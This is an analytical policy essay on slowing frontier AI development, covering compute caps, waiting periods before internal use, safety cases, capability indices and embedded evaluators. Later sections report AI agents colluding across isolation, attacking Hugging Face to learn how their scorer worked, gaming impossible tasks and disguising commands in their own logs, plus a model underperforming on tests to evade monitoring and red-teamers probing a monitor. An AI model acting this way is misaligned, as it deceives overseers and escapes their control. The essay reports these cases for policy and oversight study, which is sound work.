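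Gan's result seriously challenges the idea that safety requires slower research, but it assumes that more computing power for safety research reliably lowers the risk. Someone who thinks alignment mainly needs years of human thought, or a political settlement, will not accept that assumption. The remaining 51% is also a reason not to treat either plan as sufficient.

Proposals also differ on when a cap should begin. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would first set thresholds for automated research that poses severe risks. It would encourage a lab to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications, only after the lab crossed a threshold. The AI Futures Project wants labs to start as soon as possible. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) found caps about as good as limits on which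 models may do research, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, an approach closer to the safety cases discussed later.

### Do delayed labs simply catch up?

Critics of slowdowns argue that chips and ideas accumulate while a lab waits, so it makes up the lost ground when it resumes. People in the field call this stored potential an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, restricting training leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if progress can largely return to where it would have been without the restriction.

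Anthropic's delay comes close to meeting both. It will end on a single day, whether in January or later, and research has continued throughout. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they would improve by about 13% over six weeks, so the January run would produce a better model than the November run would have with the same computing power. If Anthropic also used chips that arrived in the meantime, it could make up more of the delay. The objection therefore largely holds against this delay as a way of slowing capabilities, but not against its stated purposes, because better protection for the weights is useful however good the model is.

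Under a perplexity limit, researchers can keep discovering methods that nobody is yet allowed to use in a large run. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods could leak, be stolen, or produce very quick growth once the limit ends. They would also restrict work on new pretraining methods. A research compute cap lets fewer unused methods accumulate because it slows the experiments themselves, but the lab still has its chips. In the example above, a lab that went from 20% back to 66% would more than triple its research computing power as quickly as it could move chips away from serving customers.

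A pause can cause a net delay even if labs move faster afterwards. If dangerous AI is 12 months away, and labs pause for six months at the halfway point and then move at double speed, they reach the dangerous level after 15 months, three months later than they would have without the pause. But the second half of the progress takes three months instead of six, which leaves less time to study the most advanced models before the dangerous ones arrive. Larsen and colleagues count a delay as harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. In this example, that depends on whether the six months gained at the halfway point are worth more than the three months lost closer to the dangerous level.

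*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that if a lab or government pauses early and lifts the pause before the critical period, it may gain no time when it matters, and may even lose some. Since nobody knows when that period will come, the essay recommends limits that can be tightened or loosened, such as caps that rise at an adjustable rate. These limits also avoid the sudden ending that makes rapid catch-up possible. Anthropic could do this in January by keeping the new run to the size it had planned for November and leaving the transferred staff where they are.

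## Waiting before a new model helps build the next one

Under a waiting period, a lab may train a new model on schedule, but for a set time afterwards it may not use that model to improve later ones. A research compute cap instead limits the lab's experiments, no matter which AI model helps run them.

### How the clock runs

Anthropic's voluntary wait and the one that Amodei proposes for American law follow the same steps.

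1. The lab finishes training a model that is more capable than its earlier ones. Anthropic's rule applies to every model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", while the proposed law would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities".
2. The clock starts. Anthropic's wait lasts 14 days. The legal one would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
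3. Safety and security staff may use the model from the first day. They can test whether it deceives its overseers, for example, or have it look for flaws in the lab's own systems.
4. Capability researchers carry on with older models. They may not have the new one write training code, design experiments or produce data for its successor.
5. The clock ends, and the capability researchers get the new model.

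Anthropic has already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the company might lengthen the 14-day wait over time. It could also drop the wait, since Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Any wait that began after the announcement could have ended no earlier than 14 December.

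The first step is unclear because training has no obvious last day. Labs save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and often keep training after a checkpoint is good enough to use. If the waiting period starts only "after training", researchers might use a nearly finished checkpoint for weeks before it begins.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more exact design. The lab would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. For a set number of days afterward, the lab could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It could keep training the same weights in the meantime, but the improved version would have a new hash and need its own wait. The lab's researchers would therefore always be working with a version at least as old as the waiting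 period.

annawang considered stopping further training during the wait as well, and decided against it for two reasons. Labs would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one held up the run, and better training methods would pile up unused. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find. A fortnight of tests may miss problems that appear only when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when a model keeps a memory of earlier work. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already doing damage.

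### Why the wait is aimed at research use

A rule against full recursive self-improvement has to distinguish mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter training data, from a model building its own successor. Distinguishing them by activity is hard because the same coding agent may both filter data and redesign a training method. A waiting period uses the model's age instead, which is much easier to check.

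Unlike the other two measures, the waiting period also puts a gap between finishing each model and using it to build the next. A lab that delays a release can still put the model to work on its successor the same day. A lab that delays pretraining gets the model later, but can use it in research as soon as it is ready. According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a short gap stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation.

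In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much stricter rule, which it thought would have further advantages. Only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. A model able to sabotage that research, or to train its successor to share its own aims, would have to wait before it got the chance. The public might also get new models before the lab's capability researchers did, which would reverse the usual order and give society more time to react. The rule has the greatest effect if AI is improving itself quickly. People who doubt that this will happen can also support the rule, since they would expect it to have few drawbacks.

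How much waiting achieves depends on how much AI now contributes to research. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could fully automate AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless there is a large deliberate slowdown.

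Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so when AI makes them more productive, a lab has good reason to buy them more chips. Part of the faster progress then comes from the chips. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast.

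A waiting period reduces only the labour. If Tadepalli is right, regulators would do better to limit the computing power that labs use for research, as the post concludes. But labs could lose more by waiting as models take over more of the thinking.

### What the waits would gain

Suppose a lab finishes a stronger model every 120 days. A 14-day wait covers about 12% of that cycle, so capability researchers can use the newest model for the other 106 days. A 60-day wait covers half the cycle, and a 90-day wait covers three quarters.

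These shares rise if the lab speeds up. With a new model every 60 days, the 14-day wait would cover 23% of the cycle, and a 60-day wait would keep researchers always one model behind. With a new model every 30 days, the 60-day wait would keep them two models behind. Amodei had this effect in mind when he called the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

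Two groups have estimated the resulting delay with the AI Futures Model. Lifland gives medians for two milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The last row of the table adds up six full waits.

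| Measure | 14-day wait | 60 to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a 120-day cycle | 12% | 50% to 75% |
| Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Six full waits | 84 days | 360 to 540 days |

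Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. They have the rule starting in January 2027 and applying to every incremental improvement in a model. Congress is very unlikely to pass a law that soon, and if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a law that took effect late that year might come after the first milestone. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that a lab keeps waiting throughout takeoff, which Anthropic has not promised to do. The medians all come from wide distributions.

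The simulated delays are much shorter than six full waits because, as Gould and Bostock point out, research continues during a wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Under the formula used for the pretraining delay, if the new model speeds research up by 26%, a 14-day wait sets research back by about three days, a 60-day wait by about 12 and a 90-day wait by about 19. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7, 30 and 45 days.

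As models contribute more to building their successors, each wait sets the lab back further, and the delays add up from one generation to the next. A repeated 14-day wait could therefore delay dangerous capabilities by weeks, even though the modeled effect of a single six-week pretraining delay is two or three days. This accumulation also explains why the later milestone moves further than the earlier one.

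Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not provide the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. By their figures, a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year. Lifland calls 60 to 90 days a good first step but recommends a longer period. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the length set by law, provided the agency uses it before the critical period rather than during it.

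### Eighty-four days

Häggström multiplied 14 days by the six generations of Claude that he thought might remain, which gives 84 days. He meant this estimate to be generous to Anthropic. It assumes that no progress happens during a wait and that no backlog of ideas builds up for researchers to use afterwards, and he thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate. The waits would delay progress by the full 84 days only if the older models were useless. The simulated delay is 37 days, less than half of that, so the modelling supports his complaint on this point.

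Häggström objects to the choice more than the arithmetic. He would be glad of three more months of life if the only alternative were full speed ahead, but Anthropic has other options, including no longer trying to build something it believes could be catastrophic. He also criticizes Amodei for recommending a longer wait but not adopting it without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

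Anyone who accepts his estimate of the danger will find this hard to answer, but even those who don't can ask how far a longer wait would set Anthropic back. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and the race with other labs. Yet if a new model speeds up research by about a quarter, going from 14 days to 60 would set Anthropic back another nine or ten days per model, or about a month a year at three models a year. This is a real loss when American labs are only a few months apart, but Amodei has just accepted a six-week delay to a pretraining run. The loss would grow as models took over more of the research, but that is a better reason to want rivals bound by the same rule later than to refuse a 60-day wait now.

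The case for a short trial is that it would teach a lab how to wait. Lifland, who wants a full pause, thinks the 14 days would have a small but real effect and be good practice. Anthropic would have to decide which models the rule covers, keep a new model away from some staff while others use it, and settle disputes about borderline projects. It would also learn how much the wait slows research. Nobody outside the company has that figure, and a legislator choosing between 14 and 90 days would need it. But others can learn from the trial only if Anthropic publishes which models waited, when each waiting period started and ended, and what exceptions it made.

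### Ways around the wait

A lab can defeat the purpose of a waiting period while following its wording, perhaps unintentionally. Most of the evidence would be in the lab's own records. The compute log that Larsen and Dean propose would record which model handled each internal request, whose access key the request used and which research jobs it led to. A checker, perhaps an embedded evaluator, could search the log for work the new model did during the wait that fed into training. As with a compute cap, the search would miss anything the lab ran on unlogged chips.

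Anthropic decides which of its models "advance the frontier", and the phrase could mean the best model on the market, the best in the company or the best anywhere. A model that is much better than its predecessor at designing training runs, but no better at law or medicine, might not advance the frontier on an overall index, even though it is the kind of model the rule is meant to cover. A sign that the rule had missed such a model would be large numbers of capability researchers switching to one that never went through the waiting period.

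A lab might also train a model to do badly on tests of AI research so that it seems exempt. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks, to bring out the hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the lab's research for signs that it did this. annawang would add a penalty for any lab that says a model is exempt and later finds that it was not.

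**Many small upgrades.** Suppose a law defined "significantly greater" as five points on a capability index, and a lab released three upgrades of two points each. If the regulator compared each version with the one before, none would have to wait, although the third would be six points better than the lab's starting model. annawang's rule avoids this by comparing a new model with the last one that completed its wait, so the third upgrade would have to wait. Without such a rule, the medians in the table are too high, because they assume that every improvement waits. An outsider could spot the problem if a lab released many minor versions without waiting and the total gain was large.

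**Capability research under a safety label.** Anthropic promised not to use a new model for research "aimed at" improving capabilities, which is a test of purpose. In Amodei's proposal for the law, the model "cannot be used to enhance" the capabilities of future models, which is closer to a test of effect. Research on getting agents to follow long instructions could pass the first test and fail the second. The staff Anthropic is transferring out of its capability teams can also use a new model from the first day. They may use it only for safety work, but they know better than most how to apply what they find to the next model.

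Larsen and Dean use a stricter test for their compute cap, which is whether research has any positive effect on capabilities. If a law applied that test to a waiting period, it would bar much useful safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests, as one option, exempting only safety research that the lab publishes. The group would drop the exemptions altogether if labs could easily abuse them or they became too complicated. To look for abuse afterward, a checker could trace the code and data used in the next training run and see how much came from "safety" projects that used the new model during the waiting period.

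**Help from outside the lab.** A lab that sells a model during its waiting period could evade the wait by buying training data that a supplier made with the model, or by training on customers' conversations. It could evade a compute cap the same way. The log that Larsen and Dean describe has a field for whether customer work feeds into training, which would show the use of conversations but not the purchase of data. A rival with no waiting period could also use the model in its own research. elifland and romeo distinguish waits that apply only inside a lab from "uniform" ones that also delay external deployment. A uniform wait would prevent most of these workarounds, but it would also keep the model from customers who have nothing to do with AI research.

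The hardest problem to fix is that a lab can use its older models to do the same job, because doing so follows the rule. By METR's latest figure, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model can handle tasks about 9% longer than a model 14 days older can, about 46% longer if the gap is 60 days, and about 77% longer if it is 90. During a two-week wait, researchers may hardly notice that their assistant is slightly worse, and they can save the hardest jobs until the wait is over.

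If a wait is working, capability research should slow down during it and speed up when it ends. Anthropic could check this in its own figures for the first few models it holds back. A burst of new jobs on the fifteenth day would suggest that researchers had merely put work off. A steady pace throughout would suggest that the old models were good enough, which would be a good argument for a longer wait.

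A longer age limit deals with the problem more directly. Under the AI Futures Project's suggested nine-month rule, the newest model could handle tasks more than five times as long as the best one researchers could use, if horizons kept doubling at the present rate. elifland and romeo also describe a freeze, which bars any model above a chosen level of capability from AI research, however old it is. A waiting period only delays the loop, because every model can eventually be used for research. A freeze would stop the loop at the chosen level, and someone would then have to decide when to lift it.

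## Deciding when a lab may go on, and whether progress has slowed

A waiting period ends on a known date, whether or not anyone has shown by then that the model is safe. Under conditional pacing, a lab may go on once it meets a specific requirement, such as having monitors that catch a given share of a model's attempts to escape. A lab that already meets the requirement loses no time, but one that can't meet it has to stay stopped.

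Amodei wants both mandatory risk assessments and capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stated safeguards. In the passages of the November essay that Lifland quotes, companies would have to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Anthropic's older requests concerned models on commercial release, so this would move the check much earlier. Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

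Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to judge how risky a step is from the ability to hold back when it is too risky. A lab that agrees to wait for a fixed time needs only self-restraint, but one that agrees to wait until a condition is met must also judge the risk correctly. Critics doubt that anyone can yet judge it correctly.

The judgement is hardest at the start of training, when there is no model to test. The lab has to forecast from earlier models, small trial runs and the planned size of the new model. Later, it can test checkpoints and the finished model.

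### One threshold from test to decision

Cyberattacks are a convenient example because OpenAI had a written threshold for them, the Critical level, and applied it to Astra in August. Suppose a law on internal use adopted part of that threshold, the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human help.

Evaluators would first have to turn the definition into a test. They might build copies of well-protected networks, give the model good tools and count its successful break-ins. They would also need to switch off its tendency to refuse, because a refusal could be mistaken for inability. If the model failed all 20 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% by the usual 95% standard, which would be high enough to be useful to an attacker with a thousand targets. A careful rule therefore treats a threshold as crossed unless the lab can show that it hasn't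 been. OpenAI did this with Astra, restricting work on the model before it had confirmed the level.

Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards, which differ by stage. Training may continue only if the weights are secured against theft, and staff may use the model only inside a sealed environment with monitors running. Public release requires protection against misuse, which a lab can apply to customers' access without changing the weights. Anthropic still does this. Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations must apply to use, are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

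The lab then writes a safety case for a specific claim, such as "our staff can use this model for three months without it breaking into anyone else's systems". The lab has to argue that the model would not try to break in, or that containment would stop it, because it can no longer argue that the model is incapable of a break-in. Bait tests like those OpenAI ran on Astra are evidence for the first argument. For the second, a team can act as a hostile model and count how many of its attempts the monitors catch.

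These rates have to be multiplied by how much the model is used. If the model attempts a break-in once in 100,000 tasks, and staff give it 10 million tasks in three months, it will make about 100 attempts. Monitors that stop 95% of them let about five through, so the safety case fails. Monitors that stop 99.9% would reduce the expected number that get through to 0.1.

Someone must then decide whether a one-in-ten chance of a break-in is acceptable. In Astra's case, OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and made the decision. Under Amodei's proposal, the company would still write its own assessment, but government agencies or organisations they license would also test the model, and the government could block the model through a defined administrative process. A law would also have to specify who sets the acceptable level of risk. If the lab set it, the government would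 do little more than check the lab's calculations.

OpenAI says it gave some staff access to an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. The condition worked in the sense that the company stopped and fixed something, but OpenAI found the problem only because it had kept the early use small and watched it closely.

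### The argument over safety cases

The AI Futures Project objects to this whole approach in the post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Its main reason is Lifland's point that risk assessment is still too immature for regulators to avoid contested judgement calls. Almost every figure in the example above is open to dispute. The rate of one attempt in 100,000 tasks would come from tests that only resemble real work, and the monitors' score would come from people imitating a model that may be more inventive than they are.

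The evidence also has to be very strong. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model would secretly work against its developers, and a regulator will accept no more than 0.25%. To meet that limit, the lab needs evidence about 100 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, which is much harder to get than evidence that the model is probably safe.

Commercial pressure makes labs less likely to stop when the evidence of danger is weak. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. The paper is about pauses that depend on what rivals do, but a borderline safety test puts a company in much the same position, because it knows that stopping will set it back but not whether its model is dangerous. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a cap on research compute. An auditor can measure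 a lab's use of chips without deciding whether its model is dangerous, although people will still argue over which projects count as capabilities research.

Defenders of conditions answer that a fixed limit slows safe and unsafe work alike. Under a 15% cap, a lab that had made a breakthrough in monitoring would get the same share for capabilities research as one that had neglected safety. With a condition, the careful lab could go on sooner, so its rivals would have a commercial reason to copy its methods. This fits Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory that a leading company can use the competition for staff and customers to spread good practices. This incentive is an advantage of conditions, provided that the decision to let a lab go on rewards safety rather than skill at writing safety cases.

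A cap also only postpones the disputed judgement of whether going faster is safe, which someone will have to make when the cap is due to be lifted. Nobody derived the 15% figure from a measurement of danger. The delay is still useful if the science improves in the meantime. While the science remains weak, a cap is a more dependable way to gain time than conditions are, and conditions make more sense as the rule for ending the cap than as a substitute for it.

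Labs' own records could show whether conditions actually constrain them. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If he is right, honest safety cases for full-speed development should soon start to fail, and a lab that kept approving all of its own would need to explain why.

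### When a model can recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. A model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over, which would make a clean result much weaker evidence.

If a set of tests exposes 99% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 0.25%. But if a dangerous model has a 30% chance of recognising the tests and hiding its intentions, the same result lowers the chance only to about 7%. Running more tests of the same kind barely helps, because a model that recognised the first batch will probably recognise the next.

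Capability thresholds have the same problem, since a model that deliberately does badly on tests will seem to be below the threshold. Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI's researchers told it to evade monitoring. That result doesn't show that Astra is inclined to do this, but a lab whose safety case relies on poor test scores now has to explain why the scores are genuine.

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from records of real work. They can also examine a model's internal workings, or start with limited, closely monitored use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. Until better methods are available, good behaviour in tests should count for less in a safety case than containment that would hold even if the model were hostile.

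### Two measures of capability

Conditional pacing need not slow a lab down if its safety work keeps up. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that a lab broke its commitment, and outsiders need a measure of capability to tell whether the frontier has slowed.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, much as an exam board might compare pupils who sat different papers. The index still works when old benchmarks become too easy, because harder ones still separate the best models. Since changing its method this autumn, Epoch can also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that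 it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index, so a high score does not show that a model can do an employee's job. The index also dates progress by when models are released, so a lab that slowed its releases while speeding up its research would appear to be slowing down.

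Perplexity, the measure Pachocki proposed for common limits, can cover models that nobody outside the lab has used. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, Pachocki argues that benchmarks go out of date quickly, while perplexity has remained a consistent measure for years and has reliably indicated new abilities. OpenAI published its own perplexity scores for the first time, measured on its internal source code. The third column of the table converts these scores, assuming natural logarithms, into the probability that the model typically gave to the token that came next.

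| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
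| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

The steps look small, but Pachocki reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first common limit should be set or when it should begin.

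Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. A score does not show what a model can do, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go, so near that limit a tiny improvement might mean a large jump in ability. Step-by-step reasoning also makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity at all. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although models improved enormously over that time through reasoning and other later stages of training.

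Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He fitted the Epoch scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (35% to 75%, allowing for error) therefore did not depend on perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether the leading labs' closed models behave the same way. If they do, a perplexity cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Progress might slow by less than that, since labs under a cap would put all their effort into improvements that don't depend on perplexity.

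The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, because newer models train on more code and OpenAI measured them on code. Ivanov's results weaken this objection, because his main finding hardly changed when he measured perplexity on code, web text and other material. A model can also become more accurate and still score worse on perplexity. The 2026 paper *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows that a model that becomes more confident will not score better unless its accuracy rises to match.

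These faults matter less for tracking a slowdown than they would in a law. An outsider only needs to compare each lab's newest model with its last one, not OpenAI with Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks the comparison within each lab matters most at first. He has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. He writes that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has not named a concrete alternative.

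### What the measures showed after September

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November. Bogaart and colleagues found that this score was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra, which was already steeper than the trend before late 2024. Ivanov gives Epoch's trend for the frontier as 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the record should have risen by about three points in the 67 days between the releases of Astra and Fable 5.2, but it rose by five.

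The other measures also suggest that progress has not slowed. OpenAI reports a steep acceleration in its models' perplexity scores in 2026, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz sees improvement resuming with GPT-5.3, a huge leap by GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. According to METR's November figures, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

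Chip supply is growing more slowly than in 2023, but this is not a sign of pacing, because the slowdown came long before the 2026 call. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, the amount added still doubles every nine months.

Nothing in the public data suggests that AI progress at the frontier slowed in the autumn of 2026, so no measurement supports the claim that the call has already slowed it.

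### Why the autumn's data cannot settle the matter

The data don't show that the call failed, either. Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after the September essay, and since pretraining alone takes weeks or months, much of the work probably came before the essay. Amodei announced Anthropic's first measures to limit speed on 30 November, after all the readings above. A pretraining run that starts in January instead of November will affect the index only when the resulting model comes out.

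Even then, the effect may be too small to see. At 16.6 points a year, a full six weeks of lost progress equals about 1.9 points on Epoch's index. If Lifland's estimate of two to three days is right, the loss is about a tenth of a point. Epoch's change of method moved the scores of recent models by about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable 5.2 is "just one data point". It gained five points instead of the expected three, and that two-point difference is only about twice the average shift from the change of method.

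A longer series would reduce the noise but would not show what the labs would have done without the call. AI was already speeding up AI research, so the old trend may be the wrong baseline. Without the call, the record might have reached 177 by November, which would make 174 a slowdown, or it might have been 174 anyway. OpenAI also had other reasons to hold back this year, including the July break-in and the poor test results of GPT-6.1 Astra. If progress slows in 2027, a chip shortage could explain it just as well as a promise.

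It would be hard to tell whether pacing slowed progress by comparing labs that adopted it with labs that did not, though researchers often use comparison groups for such questions. There are only a handful of frontier labs, they copy one another's methods, and a rival may speed up because Anthropic has slowed down.

A lab could provide better evidence by recording its plans before it changes them. It could tell an auditor when it intends to start its next run, how large the run will be, and what score it expects the model to get, then later report what it did instead. For conditional pacing, it could list every assessment that led it to stop a run or withdraw a model from staff, with the date, the reason, and the evidence that led it to resume.

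## Checking from inside the lab: embedded evaluators

A lab's record of its own plans is of little use unless someone outside the lab can compare it with what the lab did. Amodei gave that job to embedded evaluators. Of the three steps in the September essay, this was the only one that Anthropic committed to immediately and that Altman promised to match.

### What the evaluators are there to do

Amodei wants evaluators to check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment, both in finished models and in the "training pipelines and processes" that produce them.

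Outside testers rarely see any of a model's training. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days, along with Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary. With this access, an outsider can judge how capable a model looks, but not when its training began, what the lab's staff use it for, or whether anyone has recently broken a safety rule.

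By 15 October Anthropic had begun to give a METR team much more access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees have company computers, desks, and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. That may be as useful as the computers, because employees know a good deal that nobody has written down.

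The team is not allowed to see data about customers, communications covered by legal privilege, or the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, so a leak would be damaging, and because the information seldom matters for judging risk. When it does matter, staff can get approval to share it.

METR may publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove material in categories that Anthropic set in advance, and it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one. METR may then say whether it thought the removal was justified and how much access it had. If Anthropic removed something important, METR's statement would be the public's only sign of it.

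### Who has started

METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. All of the company's other evaluators are at the lowest level, where Anthropic decides what they see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, they would see more and could publish without approval.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, is one of those at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. For its review of the same subject in the February report, it received the unedited text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low for known weapons, and low but quite uncertain for new ones. Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face,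 whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI reached agreements with its four assessors a month after METR's team started at Anthropic, but it had already let outsiders in for particular projects. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, attacked the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

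Projects like these can examine a question in depth, but the lab and the visitors choose that question beforehand. For checking a promise to slow down, the main advantage of a resident evaluator is that they might notice something nobody had thought to ask about, such as an unscheduled training job.

### What METR could establish at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation so far concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. The three read from a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another, and from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning.

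With that material they could reconstruct what had happened and suggest why. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. So they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built that transcript check.

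The agents also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command as another, though always on a small scale. This matters for verifying pacing from a lab's logs, because AI agents will be running many of the jobs in those logs.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. METR could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, but not earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's planned fixes. It therefore could not tell the public whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. The first visit lasted only two days. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI could have refused further access, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, which greatly improved the report.

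Three people had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself describes as often unreliable. This was probably good enough for counting messages, but it would be a poor method if the agents had any reason to protect the models under investigation.

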